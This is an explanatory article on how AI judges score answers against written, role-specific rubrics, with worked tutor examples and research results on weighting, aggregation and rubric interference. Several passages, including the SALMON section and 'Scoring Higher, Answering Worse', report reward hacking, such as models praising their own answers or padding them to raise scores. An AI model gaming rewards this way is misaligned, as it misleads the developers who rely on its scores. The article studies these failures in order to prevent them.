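# Rubric-reading AI judges and the norms of particular roles

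## What does it mean for a judge to read a role's standard instead of learning it?

A large language model learns in two broad stages, first by predicting text and then from feedback on its own answers. People can supply some of that feedback, but not as much as training needs, so developers usually have a second model, called a *reward model*, score the answers. The model that learns from those scores is the *trained model*.

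Scoring a response requires a standard, and the right standard depends on the job. When a student pastes in a homework problem and asks for the solution, a complete worked answer is good work from a general assistant but poor work from a tutor. Warm praise is harmless between friends, but a job interviewer who gives it to one candidate and not the next has treated them unequally. Someone building an AI tutor or an AI interviewer therefore has to make sure that whatever scores it applies the standard for that role.

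A builder can give a judge a role's standard by example or in writing. To do it by example, the builder collects many judgments that people made under the standard and trains a reward model to reproduce them. The standard is then encoded in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To do it in writing, the builder gives a language model the text of the standard each time it scores an answer.

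### How a reward model learns a standard from pairs

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual way to build a *scalar reward model*. Annotators mark which of two answers to a prompt they prefer. Developers then add a small layer to a language model to convert its internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number. The resulting model outputs only this score, and its standard comes from the preference data.

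Annotators supply choices, not numbers. The bridge from one to the other is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

- $x$ is the prompt.
- $y_c$ is the answer the annotator chose.
- $y_r$ is the answer the annotator rejected.
- $r_\theta(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$.
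- $\theta$ stands for the reward model's weights.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference $z$ into a number between 0 and 1.
- $P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)$ is the resulting probability that an annotator prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$.

Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the choices people made probable, by minimising the average of $-\log P$ over all the pairs. Suppose the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. The difference is 1, so the probability is about 0.73 and the loss about 0.31. With the two scores swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, so training changes the weights more to put the pair in the right order. Adding ten points to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss, because only the difference enters the formula. A score of 2 therefore doesn't show whether an answer is good enough, for a tutor or for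 anyone else.

The formula has no term for the standard either. The annotators had a standard, often a written guide, but Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardAnything* that most preference datasets record only which answer won. An annotator working for a tutoring company might reject an answer because it gave the solution away, rambled, or was rude, and the record would look the same in each case. The loss used to train the reward model favours any pattern in the text that predicts the winner, even one unrelated to the standard. A well-known result is a reward model that favours longer answers over more accurate ones. Developers also commonly discard the annotators' judgements of *how much* better the winner was. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the Llama 2 team used this information, but the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing gains.

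When a judge model learns a role's standard, it stores the standard only in its weights, where nobody can read it. To find out what the model rewards, its owner has to give it answers and look at the scores.

Vague guidance makes matters worse because annotators fill the gaps themselves. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment in which annotators ranked answers to users who had raised self-harm. Some favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Fixing such a fault often means relabelling old data or collecting new data, and the same work is needed whenever the guidelines change. Replacing human annotators with an AI labeller doesn't entirely solve the problem. Mu and colleagues warn that part of a behaviour specification can get lost whenever developers turn rules into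 a labelled dataset and then train a reward model on it.

### Moving the standard into the input

A *judge* is a language model that reads a prompt, an answer and a written standard and returns a verdict or a score, usually with written reasons. Researchers also call it a generative reward model. Yu and colleagues write its task as a function $S(P, Q, X) \to \mathbb{R}$, where $P$ is the principle to apply, $Q$ the prompt, $X$ the answer and $\mathbb{R}$ the real numbers. Unlike $r_\theta(x, y)$, this function takes the standard as an argument.

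The extra slot matters when two users of the same judge want different things. The operator of a customer-service chatbot may want brevity where the operator of a research assistant wants detail, so the judge should rank the same two answers to the same prompt in opposite orders for them. An ordinary scalar reward model ranks the answers the same way for both operators. Reversing that order typically takes new preference data and another round of training, whereas an operator using a judge can replace $P$ instead.

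A language model used as a judge isn't necessarily given an explicit standard to read. A well-known judging prompt, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces, asks the model to consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. Those words leave nearly everything to the judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the common practice of using a language model as a judge, which typically relies on implicit criteria, from rubric-guided evaluation, which relies on explicit, structured ones. Mu and colleagues similarly criticize early methods that steered AI feedback with principles as broad as choosing the less harmful response.

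A *rubric* is the written list of *criteria* that the judge receives when it scores, along with any weights and descriptions of levels. The idea comes from educational measurement, and Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. They want criteria to be written in natural language, explicitly structured, separate enough for a judge to check each alone, and precise enough for another judge to repeat the check. Some rubrics use a graded score for each dimension of quality. Others, called *checklists*, reduce every criterion to a yes/no question. Combining the verdicts on each criterion into one score is a further step called *aggregation*. Chen and colleagues use the term "domain-norm" for rubrics that draw their criteria from professional standards such as statutes or financial guidelines.

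For a role, the text needs to cover more than the quality of one answer. A *role specification* is a written description of a role and the principles that whoever fills it must follow. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether models keep to their roles under pressure from users, adds the situation in which the role operates. Each principle in its specifications has a plain statement and a description of what counts as a clear breach, a partial violation and full adherence. The study includes specifications for several roles, and bases the three below on public professional or regulatory standards.

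| Role | Public standard behind it | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor | National Education Association code of ethics | Academic integrity; confidentiality; a bounded teaching role; individual differences |
| Financial adviser | Fiduciary standards for financial planners | Fiduciary duty; integrity and compliance; a bounded advisory role; confidentiality |
| Job interviewer | US Uniform Guidelines on employee selection | Fairness and affective neutrality; structured assessment; confidentiality; a bounded assessor role |

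Under the tutor's principle of academic integrity, giving a complete solution that leaves the student nothing to reason about is a clear breach. Full adherence means offering Socratic questions, hints and partial scaffolding. A judge marking for general helpfulness could easily rank the complete solution higher. Among the models that Ghate and colleagues tested, failures clustered where a specification required them to withhold help that the user was asking for. In that study, the model playing the tutor receives the specification as its instructions, and the judge scores each reply against the same principles.

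### Why the role should supply the standard

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that annotators judge "goodness of a kind" when they answer questions such as how well a response follows the instructions. Annotators assess the response as one might assess a summary or a piece of tutoring, not by what would be best overall or best for themselves. If that is right, their preferences derive from a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and the data are evidence of that standard rather than the thing to aim at. This challenges the idea that, with enough preference data, a single reward model could learn what people want from an answer regardless of the role of whoever gives it.

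Tan and colleagues therefore think that a reward model that learned from one kind of judgment in one context can be a reasonable guide there but is unlikely to generalise beyond it. It also follows that an AI system serving someone in a particular role should meet the normative criteria appropriate to that role. For a general-purpose assistant, they propose the ideal of a good assistant, who, for instance, respects a person's autonomy in hard choices and may refuse a request to harm others.

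The argument supports having role standards more strongly than it supports writing them down. Tan and colleagues accept that training on human preferences already aligns models with role-specific norms in effect, even if practitioners don't describe it that way. They also accept scalar rewards in narrow settings where people readily trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or doing maths homework. They describe an intermediate option in which developers train separate reward models for separate values and reweight them by context, which the user sets by choosing a mode or writing a system prompt. A developer could accept all of this and still train one scalar reward model for tutors and another for financial advisers.

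The same work also claims that the people with a stake in a role should negotiate and agree on its standards, which gives written standards the advantage. Teachers, parents and students could argue over a page of criteria, but it is hard to see how they could negotiate over a set of weights. They might also notice discrimination that a vote among annotators would miss. Tan and colleagues note that if most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a model that learns from their majority judgment will almost certainly cause harm.

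Psychology offers a different reason to start from roles. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who tells a chatbot that they feel lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot declines to discuss the user's personal life and suggests looking for other resources. This reply seems badly out of line from a mental health screener, but from a maths tutor or a financial adviser it can pass for a sensible boundary, even if the user still finds it frustrating. The prompt and answer are the same in both cases, so a scorer that receives only those lacks a fact the verdict depends on, which is the chatbot's role.

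Earp and colleagues explain such differences with a model of four functions that relationships can serve: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. Each type of relationship calls for some of these functions and rules out others, with varying strength. A parent who fails to feed a hungry child violates a strong norm of care, while a restaurant owner who does not feed a non-paying customer is blamed less, or not at all. In a US sample, measured norms of this kind predicted people's moral judgments about a range of behaviours better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did. That evidence covers human relationships in one country. It does not show how far the norms carry over to AI systems, especially since a company provides the AI and shapes its interactions with users.

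Earp and colleagues also caution that their model describes the expectations people hold, and does not establish that those expectations are desirable or that people's moral judgments are correct. What counts as respectful behaviour towards a superior, for example, varies from one society to another. A developer writing a rubric could use a survey to learn what clients expect of a financial adviser, but somebody would still have to decide whether a judge should enforce those expectations.

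### What a written standard promises

Advocates of written standards say that people can inspect the standard and change it without retraining the scorer. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) makes both claims about a related problem, sorting safe from unsafe content. It says that a traditional safety classifier, which learns from thousands of labelled examples, "never actually sees the safety policy". The classifier has to infer the policy from what the examples have in common, and a new policy means training again. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the text of the policy along with the content, and return a classification with their reasoning. A developer can review that reasoning, revise the policy text and run the model again.

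A judge that reads a written standard is not automatically more accurate than one that learns from examples. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform a model that reasons from the policy, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. Comparisons of reward models are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that judges tend to trail other reward models on benchmarks, whereas *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that generative reward models typically beat scalar ones in some reasoning tasks when both start from the same base model. A firm with a large archive of well-judged tutoring sessions might reasonably prefer to train on it, particularly if its best tutors know things that nobody has managed to write down.

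Liu and colleagues expect explicit criteria to make a reward easier to audit, but warn that a rubric that omits an important requirement can produce a misleading score even when the judge's written feedback is fluent.

Both promises hold only if the judge applies the text it receives. This is easy to forget because the notation $S(P, Q, X)$ leaves out the judge's own weights. A judge is also a trained model, with learned tendencies about what a good answer looks like. If those tendencies favour complete solutions strongly enough, the tutor's rubric will describe what the developer asked for but not what the judge rewards, and editing the rubric would not change the scores. The basic check is to hold the prompt and the answer fixed, replace the general-helpfulness rubric with the tutor's, and see whether the score for the full worked solution goes down.

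## How does a judge turn a role's rubric into a score?

Suppose a student solving $3x + 5 = 20$ writes $3x = 25$, gets stuck, and asks an AI tutor for the solution. In one possible reply, the tutor points out that the student added 5 instead of subtracting it, then works through to $x = 5$. In another, the tutor gives only a hint, asking what the student could do to both sides to get rid of the 5.

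Scoring these replies against a written standard takes four steps. Someone writes the criteria, then decides how much each one counts. The judge reaches a verdict on each criterion, and an aggregation step combines the verdicts into a number. A choice at any step can change which reply scores highest.

### Writing the criteria

A role specification is usually too general for a judge to score with directly. For example, a tutor's principle of academic integrity doesn't identify the final step of a particular equation. Experts can write criteria for each prompt, as physicians did for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. But their time is expensive, so developers often have a language model write the criteria.

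Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, asked a model to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt in medicine and science, using a reference answer as a guide. They wanted criteria that reflect expert knowledge, cover common mistakes as well as strengths, and can each be checked by a judge without outside information. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe metabolic acidosis over the first four hours. The rubric has separate criteria for applying the right formula, recommending about 150 mEq, and explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. An answer that only calculates the full 780 mEq would meet the first criterion and fail the other two.

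Researchers disagree about what the model that writes the rubric should see. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *RubricHub* that criteria written from the prompt alone tend to become generic or poorly matched to real answers, so their generator also reads a sample response. They then merge the suggestions of several models and compare two very good responses to find criteria that distinguish exceptional responses from excellent ones. For medical and writing prompts, this produces more than 30 criteria on average.

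Liu and Wang (2026) take the opposite view in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*. Their system, ReVeR, released in October 2026, writes the rubric from the instruction alone, because a model that derives criteria from a set of responses may overlook a requirement that all of them meet or all of them break. On instruction-following prompts for which experts had also written rubrics, ReVeR's criteria came closer to the experts' than those of a rival system that had learned from contrasts between responses, with an F1 score of 46 to the rival's 35. F1 combines the share of expert criteria that a system finds with the share of its own criteria that match an expert's.

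A generator needs the role specification as an input to write a rubric for a role, even if it already has the prompt and a sample response. The student's message asks for the solution, so a generator given only the message could reasonably require the final answer. A reference answer from a general assistant would also contain the final answer. ReVeR's generator has a slot for such context, but Liu and Wang left it empty in all their experiments.

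A role's specification isn't enough by itself. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a model using the same four generic criteria for every prompt, it did worse than models trained with prompt-specific rubrics, because the generic criteria missed what each question required. A tutor's rubric probably needs to apply the role's fixed principles to the details of each problem, so that "leaves the final step to the student" becomes "does not state that $x = 5$".

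### Giving each criterion a weight

Suppose the tutoring company chooses four criteria. Leaving the final step to the student has a weight of 4. Asking a guiding question, naming the student's error and getting the mathematics right each have a weight of 2.

Here the company chose the weights by hand. Developers can also learn weights from preference data, derive them from correlations among the criteria, or adjust them during training, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026). Gunjal and colleagues had the generator label each criterion and converted the labels to numbers: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. They worded pitfalls positively for scoring, as in "avoids misinformation", so that an answer earns the points by avoiding the mistake. Other rubrics describe the bad behaviour itself and give it a negative weight.

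The weights may matter less than expected. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels, the trained model scored 38.8% on a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, compared with 37.2% with the labels. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so in that experiment, having a wide range of criteria helped more than labeling their importance.

That result may not apply to a role's rubric. Many criteria in a medical rubric reward the same thing, a thorough and accurate answer, whereas only one or two criteria may distinguish a tutor from a general assistant. With equal weights, the hint in the example would still outscore the worked solution, but by 0.75 to 0.5 instead of 0.8 to 0.4. Weights also don't resolve some conflicts, such as what a tutor should do when naming the error would give away the answer.

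### Reaching a verdict on each criterion

Most commonly, the judge receives the prompt, the reply and one criterion, and returns true or false with an explanation. Its instructions also include rules for reading the criterion. Under the judge prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a reply must meet every part of a criterion, but it doesn't need to include every item in a list that follows words like "such as". A tutor could therefore satisfy "offers support such as hints, questions or diagrams" with a hint alone.

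Zhang and colleagues trained small models on medical and scientific questions, using two judges that gave either true/false verdicts or scores from 0 to 10. The 0–10 scores produced better models in 10 of 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 with the larger judge. Yet the larger judge's verdicts were less accurate on the 0–10 scale, as measured against a majority vote of three stronger models. The finer scores probably helped training because they produced fewer ties. In this kind of training, the model learns from differences between the scores of several replies to the same prompt, so it learns nothing when all the replies score the same.

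Graded scores also complicate the weights. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* points out that a judge may score good replies far above bad ones on one criterion but only slightly above them on another. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to replies that ask a guiding question and 0.2 to those that don't, but gives 0.7 to replies that name the error and 0.5 to those that don't. Asking the question then raises the total score three and a half times as much as naming the error, even though the rubric weights them equally and the judge has assessed both correctly.

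The order in which the judge gives its verdict and explanation also matters. Zhang and colleagues trained the best models in 12 of 16 settings when the verdict came first. They suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken explanation and then follow it to the wrong verdict. But an explanation written after the verdict can't be the reasoning that produced it, which is a drawback for anyone reviewing the scores.

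Software can check some criteria without a language model's opinion. Li and colleagues send requirements such as word counts to ordinary software, and ReVeR's judge can write and run short Python programs. In one of Liu and Wang's test cases, the user wanted a reply containing the letter "p" at least 15 times. ReVeR's judge counted 16 in one reply and 13 in the other, and preferred the first in all six runs. A rival judge had the same criterion but only read the replies, and it chose the wrong one every time. Software could check the tutor's algebra in the same way, but not whether a question guides the student.

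### Adding up the verdicts

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* gives the standard formula for combining the verdicts:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

- $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the reply.
- $K$ is the number of criteria.
- $c_k$ is criterion number $k$, and $w_k$ is its weight.
- $s(c_k, x, y)$ is the judge's score for the reply on that criterion, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
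- $r(x, y)$ is the total score, which becomes the reward in training.

Gunjal and colleagues call this *explicit aggregation*. They divide the sum by the total weight, so scores run from 0 to 1 and can be compared between prompts with long and short rubrics. The table applies the formula to the two replies, first with the tutor's rubric and then with one for general help.

| Rubric | Criterion | Weight | Worked solution | Hint |
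|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Leaves the final step to the student | 4 | Fail | Pass |
| Tutor | Asks a guiding question | 2 | Fail | Pass |
| Tutor | Names the student's error | 2 | Pass | Fail |
| Tutor | Correct mathematics | 2 | Pass | Pass |
| | **Tutor score** | 10 | **0.4** | **0.8** |
| General help | Gives the final answer | 4 | Pass | Fail |
| General help | Correct mathematics | 2 | Pass | Pass |
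| General help | Names the student's error | 2 | Pass | Fail |
| General help | Clear layout | 2 | Pass | Pass |
| | **General-help score** | 10 | **1.0** | **0.4** |

The replies are the same in both halves of the table, but the winner changes with the rubric.

Suppose the judge makes one mistake with the tutor's rubric. The worked solution ends by inviting the student to check the answer, and the judge counts this as leaving the final step to the student. The worked solution gains 4 points out of 10, so its score rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and ties with the hint. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) notes that a change in one criterion moves the total by exactly that criterion's weighted share. A mistaken pass on the guiding question would have raised the worked solution only to 0.6. Misreading the heaviest criterion changes the score most, and in a role's rubric that criterion may well be the one that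 departs furthest from ordinary helpfulness.

Judges often get single criteria wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three inexpensive current models in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* and found that they agreed with human raters on 70% to 80% of HealthBench criteria. If a judge were right 75% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all four of the tutor's criteria right for about a third of replies.

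Adding a second judge may not help much. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested two classifiers that return probabilities without written reasoning. When these classifiers were most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer at least 86% of the time. If the errors had been independent, they would have matched about half the time.

### Letting the judge do the adding

In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole rubric with its importance labels and returns one overall rating, so nobody has to choose a formula or numerical weights. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two methods by using each to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 scientific ones. The model generated 16 answers to each prompt. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

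The main baseline was a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Implicit aggregation, which did better overall than the weighted sum, improved on this baseline's results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31% improvement on a score of 20% would bring it to about 26%.

The HealthBench gain may be inflated because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training scores and graded the final answers. A model that had learned what GPT-4o-mini scores highly would score higher on that test even if its answers were no better. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so this bias is less likely to explain the smaller gain there.

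Part of the improvement also came from the reference answers used to write the rubrics. In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge used | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer only | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
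| A rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric and a reference answer were about equally useful alone, and the best result came from using one to write the other. Rubrics helped weaker judges most. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the trained model scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it scored 27.9% with rubrics and 25.3% without.

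The main drawback of implicit aggregation for a role is that it hides the judge's verdicts on individual criteria. The judge's instructions in this study called for a single number and no explanation. If the worked solution received 7 out of 10, the tutoring company couldn't tell whether the judge had failed to detect that it gave away the answer, or had detected this and given it little weight. Gunjal and colleagues say that explicit weights are easier to interpret but can be brittle and hard to tune, and they leave the choice to the developer.

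### When some criteria are not negotiable

A weighted sum lets a reply make up for failing one criterion by passing others. Suppose the company adds three easy criteria to the tutor's rubric, worth 2 points each, for a friendly tone, a clear layout and correct notation. If both replies pass all three, the worked solution rises from 0.4 to 0.63 and the hint only from 0.8 to 0.88, so giving away the answer now lowers a reply's score much less than before.

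*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this effect by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scoring them again. Mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model trained on such scores could learn *reward hacking*, which means raising its score without improving its answers in the way the rubric's writers wanted.

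ReVeR deals with this by dividing criteria into two types. A *hard rule* is an explicit requirement whose violation makes a reply unacceptable, and the judge scores it 0 or 1. If there isn't enough evidence, the score is 0. A *principle* is a quality that a reply can have to a greater or lesser degree, such as clarity, and the judge scores it from 0 to 100. The total is

$$S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

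where $h$ is the number of hard rules that the reply satisfies and $\bar{p}$ is its average score on the principles. The second term can never exceed $100/101$, which is just under 1. A reply that satisfies one more hard rule therefore always wins, however well the other does on principles. The principles only break ties.

ReVeR works best when hard rules decide between two replies. On one set of instruction-following prompts, it chose the better reply in 76% of the pairs that hard rules decided, but only 43% of those that principles decided. Much of what a role requires, such as responding well to differences between students, would have to be a principle. ReVeR also counts all hard rules equally, so a reply that breaks the most important one can tie with a reply that breaks a minor one.

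A stricter method makes the whole score depend on the essential criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the score is zero if the reply fails one essential criterion or only partially meets two. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the reply meets all of them. Each group also has a failure clause, which names something that voids the group's credit whatever else the reply contains. For example, a tutor might lose the credit by stating the final answer anywhere in the reply.

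The next table applies these methods to the tutor example. In the second row, leaving the final step and correct mathematics are hard rules, and the other two criteria are principles scored 0 or 100. In the third, leaving the final step is the only essential criterion. In the fourth, leaving the final step and asking a guiding question form one group, the other two criteria form another, and there are no failure clauses. The last two columns each add one mistake by the judge. Scores range from 0 to just under 3 in the second row and from 0 to 1 in the other rows.

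| Aggregation | Worked solution | Hint | Worked solution, if the judge wrongly passes it on the final step | Hint, if the judge overlooks its guiding question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Hard rules first | 1.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Essential criterion as a gate | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Groups that must hold together | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

If the judge's verdicts are accurate, the hint outscores the worked solution under every method. Hard rules and gates increase the penalty for giving away the answer, but they don't help when the judge fails to notice that a reply has done so. Grouping does help in that case, because the worked solution still lacks a guiding question and so gets no credit for the group. But grouping also means a good reply can lose all its credit if the judge wrongly fails it on one criterion. A developer who knows whether a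 judge more often passes or fails criteria by mistake can choose a method accordingly.

Criteria can also depend on one another. Credit for naming the student's error makes little sense if the tutor's own mathematics is wrong, but a weighted sum still includes it. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes drawing these dependencies as a graph and using it to adjust the judge's scores before adding them up.

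### Judging criteria one at a time or together

The judge can assess each criterion in a separate call or the whole rubric in one. A single call is cheaper and can still return a verdict for every criterion, so the verdicts can still be combined in a weighted sum. The traditional worry about a single call is the halo effect, which psychologists first documented in human raters. A good impression on one trait raises the ratings for others. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore follow earlier advice to judge criteria separately. They note that this multiplies the number of calls by the number of criteria but raises the cost by much less.

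*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), an August paper from researchers at Peking University and Tencent, tested how much a verdict depends on the other criteria beside it. Ideally it shouldn't depend on them at all. The researchers call any such dependence *rubric interference*, and they looked for it in four ways:

- They compared the verdict on a criterion alone with the verdict on it in the full rubric.
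- They compared verdicts in smaller and larger sets of criteria.
- They changed the order of the criteria.
- They added irrelevant criteria from other conversations.

Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, gave the same verdict on 89% of HealthBench criteria whether it judged them alone or together. Because each conversation has many criteria, all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. In random sets of four criteria, the size of the tutor's rubric, all four matched 60% of the time. Every model agreed with itself at least 98% of the time when it repeated the same evaluation, so chance variation doesn't explain the differences.

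In one case, a smaller Qwen3 model gave different scores when it judged three criteria together instead of separately. The task was to fill in a missing term from business ethics, and the reply gave a plausible term without a source. When the model judged factual support alone, it gave 3 out of 5, noting that the idea was accurate but lacked a citation. When it judged the three criteria together, it wrote that the reply offered no factual evidence and gave 2. Its score for comprehension rose from 3 to 4.

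Zhang and colleagues found that judging criteria together also made verdicts less accurate in 7 of 8 settings. Their smaller judge, with 3 billion parameters, also became more lenient, especially towards criteria near the beginning and middle of the rubric. A larger judge changed much less. If a small judge treated the tutor's rubric the same way, putting "leaves the final step" first would make a mistaken pass on it more likely, and that mistake would let the worked solution tie on score.

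The repair proposed in the August paper, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), trains the judge to behave in a joint evaluation as it does when it sees one criterion at a time. It needs no human labels:

1. The judge evaluates a reply on all the criteria together.
2. Software splits the judge's text into the passages about each criterion.
3. A slowly updated copy of the judge processes each passage with only the relevant criterion in view, and assigns probabilities to the words.
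4. Training moves the judge's own word probabilities towards the copy's.

A second part of the training objective preserves the output format. The training also shuffles the criteria and sometimes adds irrelevant ones, so that the judge learns to ignore the order of the criteria and any that are irrelevant.

On ResearchQA, a benchmark of scientific questions, SARA raised the share of replies with fully matching verdicts from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B. Gains on HealthBench were smaller, and Qwen3-32B stayed at 36%. Verdicts can also be consistent and still wrong. After SARA, Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts on HealthBench agreed with those of GPT-4.1, a stronger OpenAI model, 73% of the time, down from 77%. For the other three models, agreement rose by only 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points. The researchers didn't compare the verdicts with human ones.

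SARA also assumes that the verdict a judge gives when it sees a criterion alone is the right one to copy, though the researchers acknowledge that related criteria sometimes provide useful context. A judge that sees "asks a guiding question" next to "leaves the final step to the student" might better understand the purpose of the second, and SARA cannot keep that benefit while removing the harm. The method also works less well for models that reason at length before answering, because their reasoning mixes several criteria in one passage, which makes it harder to split. For a 14-billion-parameter model reasoning this way, fully matching verdicts on ResearchQA rose only from 22% to 29%.

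## Can a judge follow a standard it was not trained on?

A tutoring company's rubric will probably be new to the judge. If a judge could apply only the standards in its training data, the company would have to retrain it for every new role, and writing the standard down would save little work. Researchers therefore train a judge on one set of written principles and test it on another. By November 2026 they had good evidence that a judge can apply unfamiliar principles about content, tone and style. The evidence was weaker for standards that penalize answers most people would like, as the tutor's rubric does.

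### Early attempts

*SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) trained a reward model that reads a few written principles before scoring an answer. A language model first compared pairs of answers under one principle at a time. The researchers then gave each training example a random handful of principles and reversed some of them. For example, the principle of conciseness could become an instruction to favour answers that avoid the question. The principle on which the two answers differed most decided the winner. Because the same answer could win in one example and lose in another, the reward model had to read the principles to predict the result.

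This let Sun and colleagues counter reward hacking without collecting fresh preference data, the usual remedy. In early runs, the trained model raised its score by praising its own answers, giving general advice instead of solutions, and adding extra examples after it had solved a maths problem. Sun and colleagues wrote one new principle against each habit and kept the same reward model. A tutoring company could leave out the third principle, since extra examples might be good teaching. However, as Yu and colleagues later pointed out, the work on SALMON did not systematically test principles unlike those in training.

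A more direct test came from Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. They note that annotators sometimes agree on the better of two answers only about 65% of the time, partly because each annotator imagines a different situation. They split a reward model's error into two parts:

$$|\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_c| + |\hat{\Delta}_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}|$$

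- $c$ is the real context, and $\hat{c}$ is the context that the reward model assumes.
- $\Delta_c$ is the true difference in value between two answers in the real context.
- $\hat{\Delta}_c$ is the reward model's estimate of that difference when it knows the real context.
- $\hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}$ is its estimate in the context it assumes.

Suppose a hint is worth 4 points more than the worked solution when a tutor gives it. A reward model told that it is scoring a tutor estimates the difference at 3 points. One that scores the answers as if a general assistant had given them estimates −6, which puts the worked solution ahead. The second estimate is off by 10 points, of which 9 come from using the wrong role and 1 from misjudging the answers within the right one. Supplying the role's standard removes the 9-point error. Whether that is enough depends on how well the model applies the standard.

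To measure this, Pitis and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preferred answer. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One draft should win if the context specifies nutritional facts and history, and the other if it specifies the effect on the food industry. Without the context, a reward model has no basis for choosing between them. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model, mostly on such examples, with some ordinary preference data, and tested it on new prompts. They expressed the context as a one-sentence criterion, a short scenario explaining why the user was asking, or a general profile of the user.

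| Context supplied | Fine-tuned reward model | The same model before fine-tuning | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| One-sentence criterion | 98.5% | 86.7% | 90.1% |
| Scenario | 96.2% | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| User profile | 80.3% | 70.7% | 73.8% |

Accuracy fell as the context became less specific. A judge given a scenario or a profile has to work out which quality to look for, because no criterion states it. Telling a judge only that it is scoring a maths tutor is closer to giving it a scenario, so these results suggest that developers would do better to spell out the criteria.

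The highest scores are also partly due to easy examples. Pitis and colleagues prioritized valid examples over difficult ones, and the draft that should win on economics includes a statement that it takes "an economic perspective". On a separate dataset that other researchers had built from system prompts, the fine-tuned model scored 78.7%, still well ahead of GPT-4 Turbo's 64.0%.

### Training a judge on 150 principles

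RewardAnything, the judge that Yu and colleagues built, put the question of unfamiliar standards at the centre of its design. They made it in five steps:

1. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for a new benchmark, RABench.
2. Several language models answered each prompt while trying to follow a given principle.
3. Four models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3) separately scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they followed the principle, and ranked them.
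4. An algorithm searched the four rankings for the longest list of answers in which at least three of the four models supported the order of every pair. This list became the core of the reference ranking.
5. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 20 evaluations of each set of answers, with reasoning, scores and a ranking. Reinforcement learning made the evaluations that came closest to the reference more likely.

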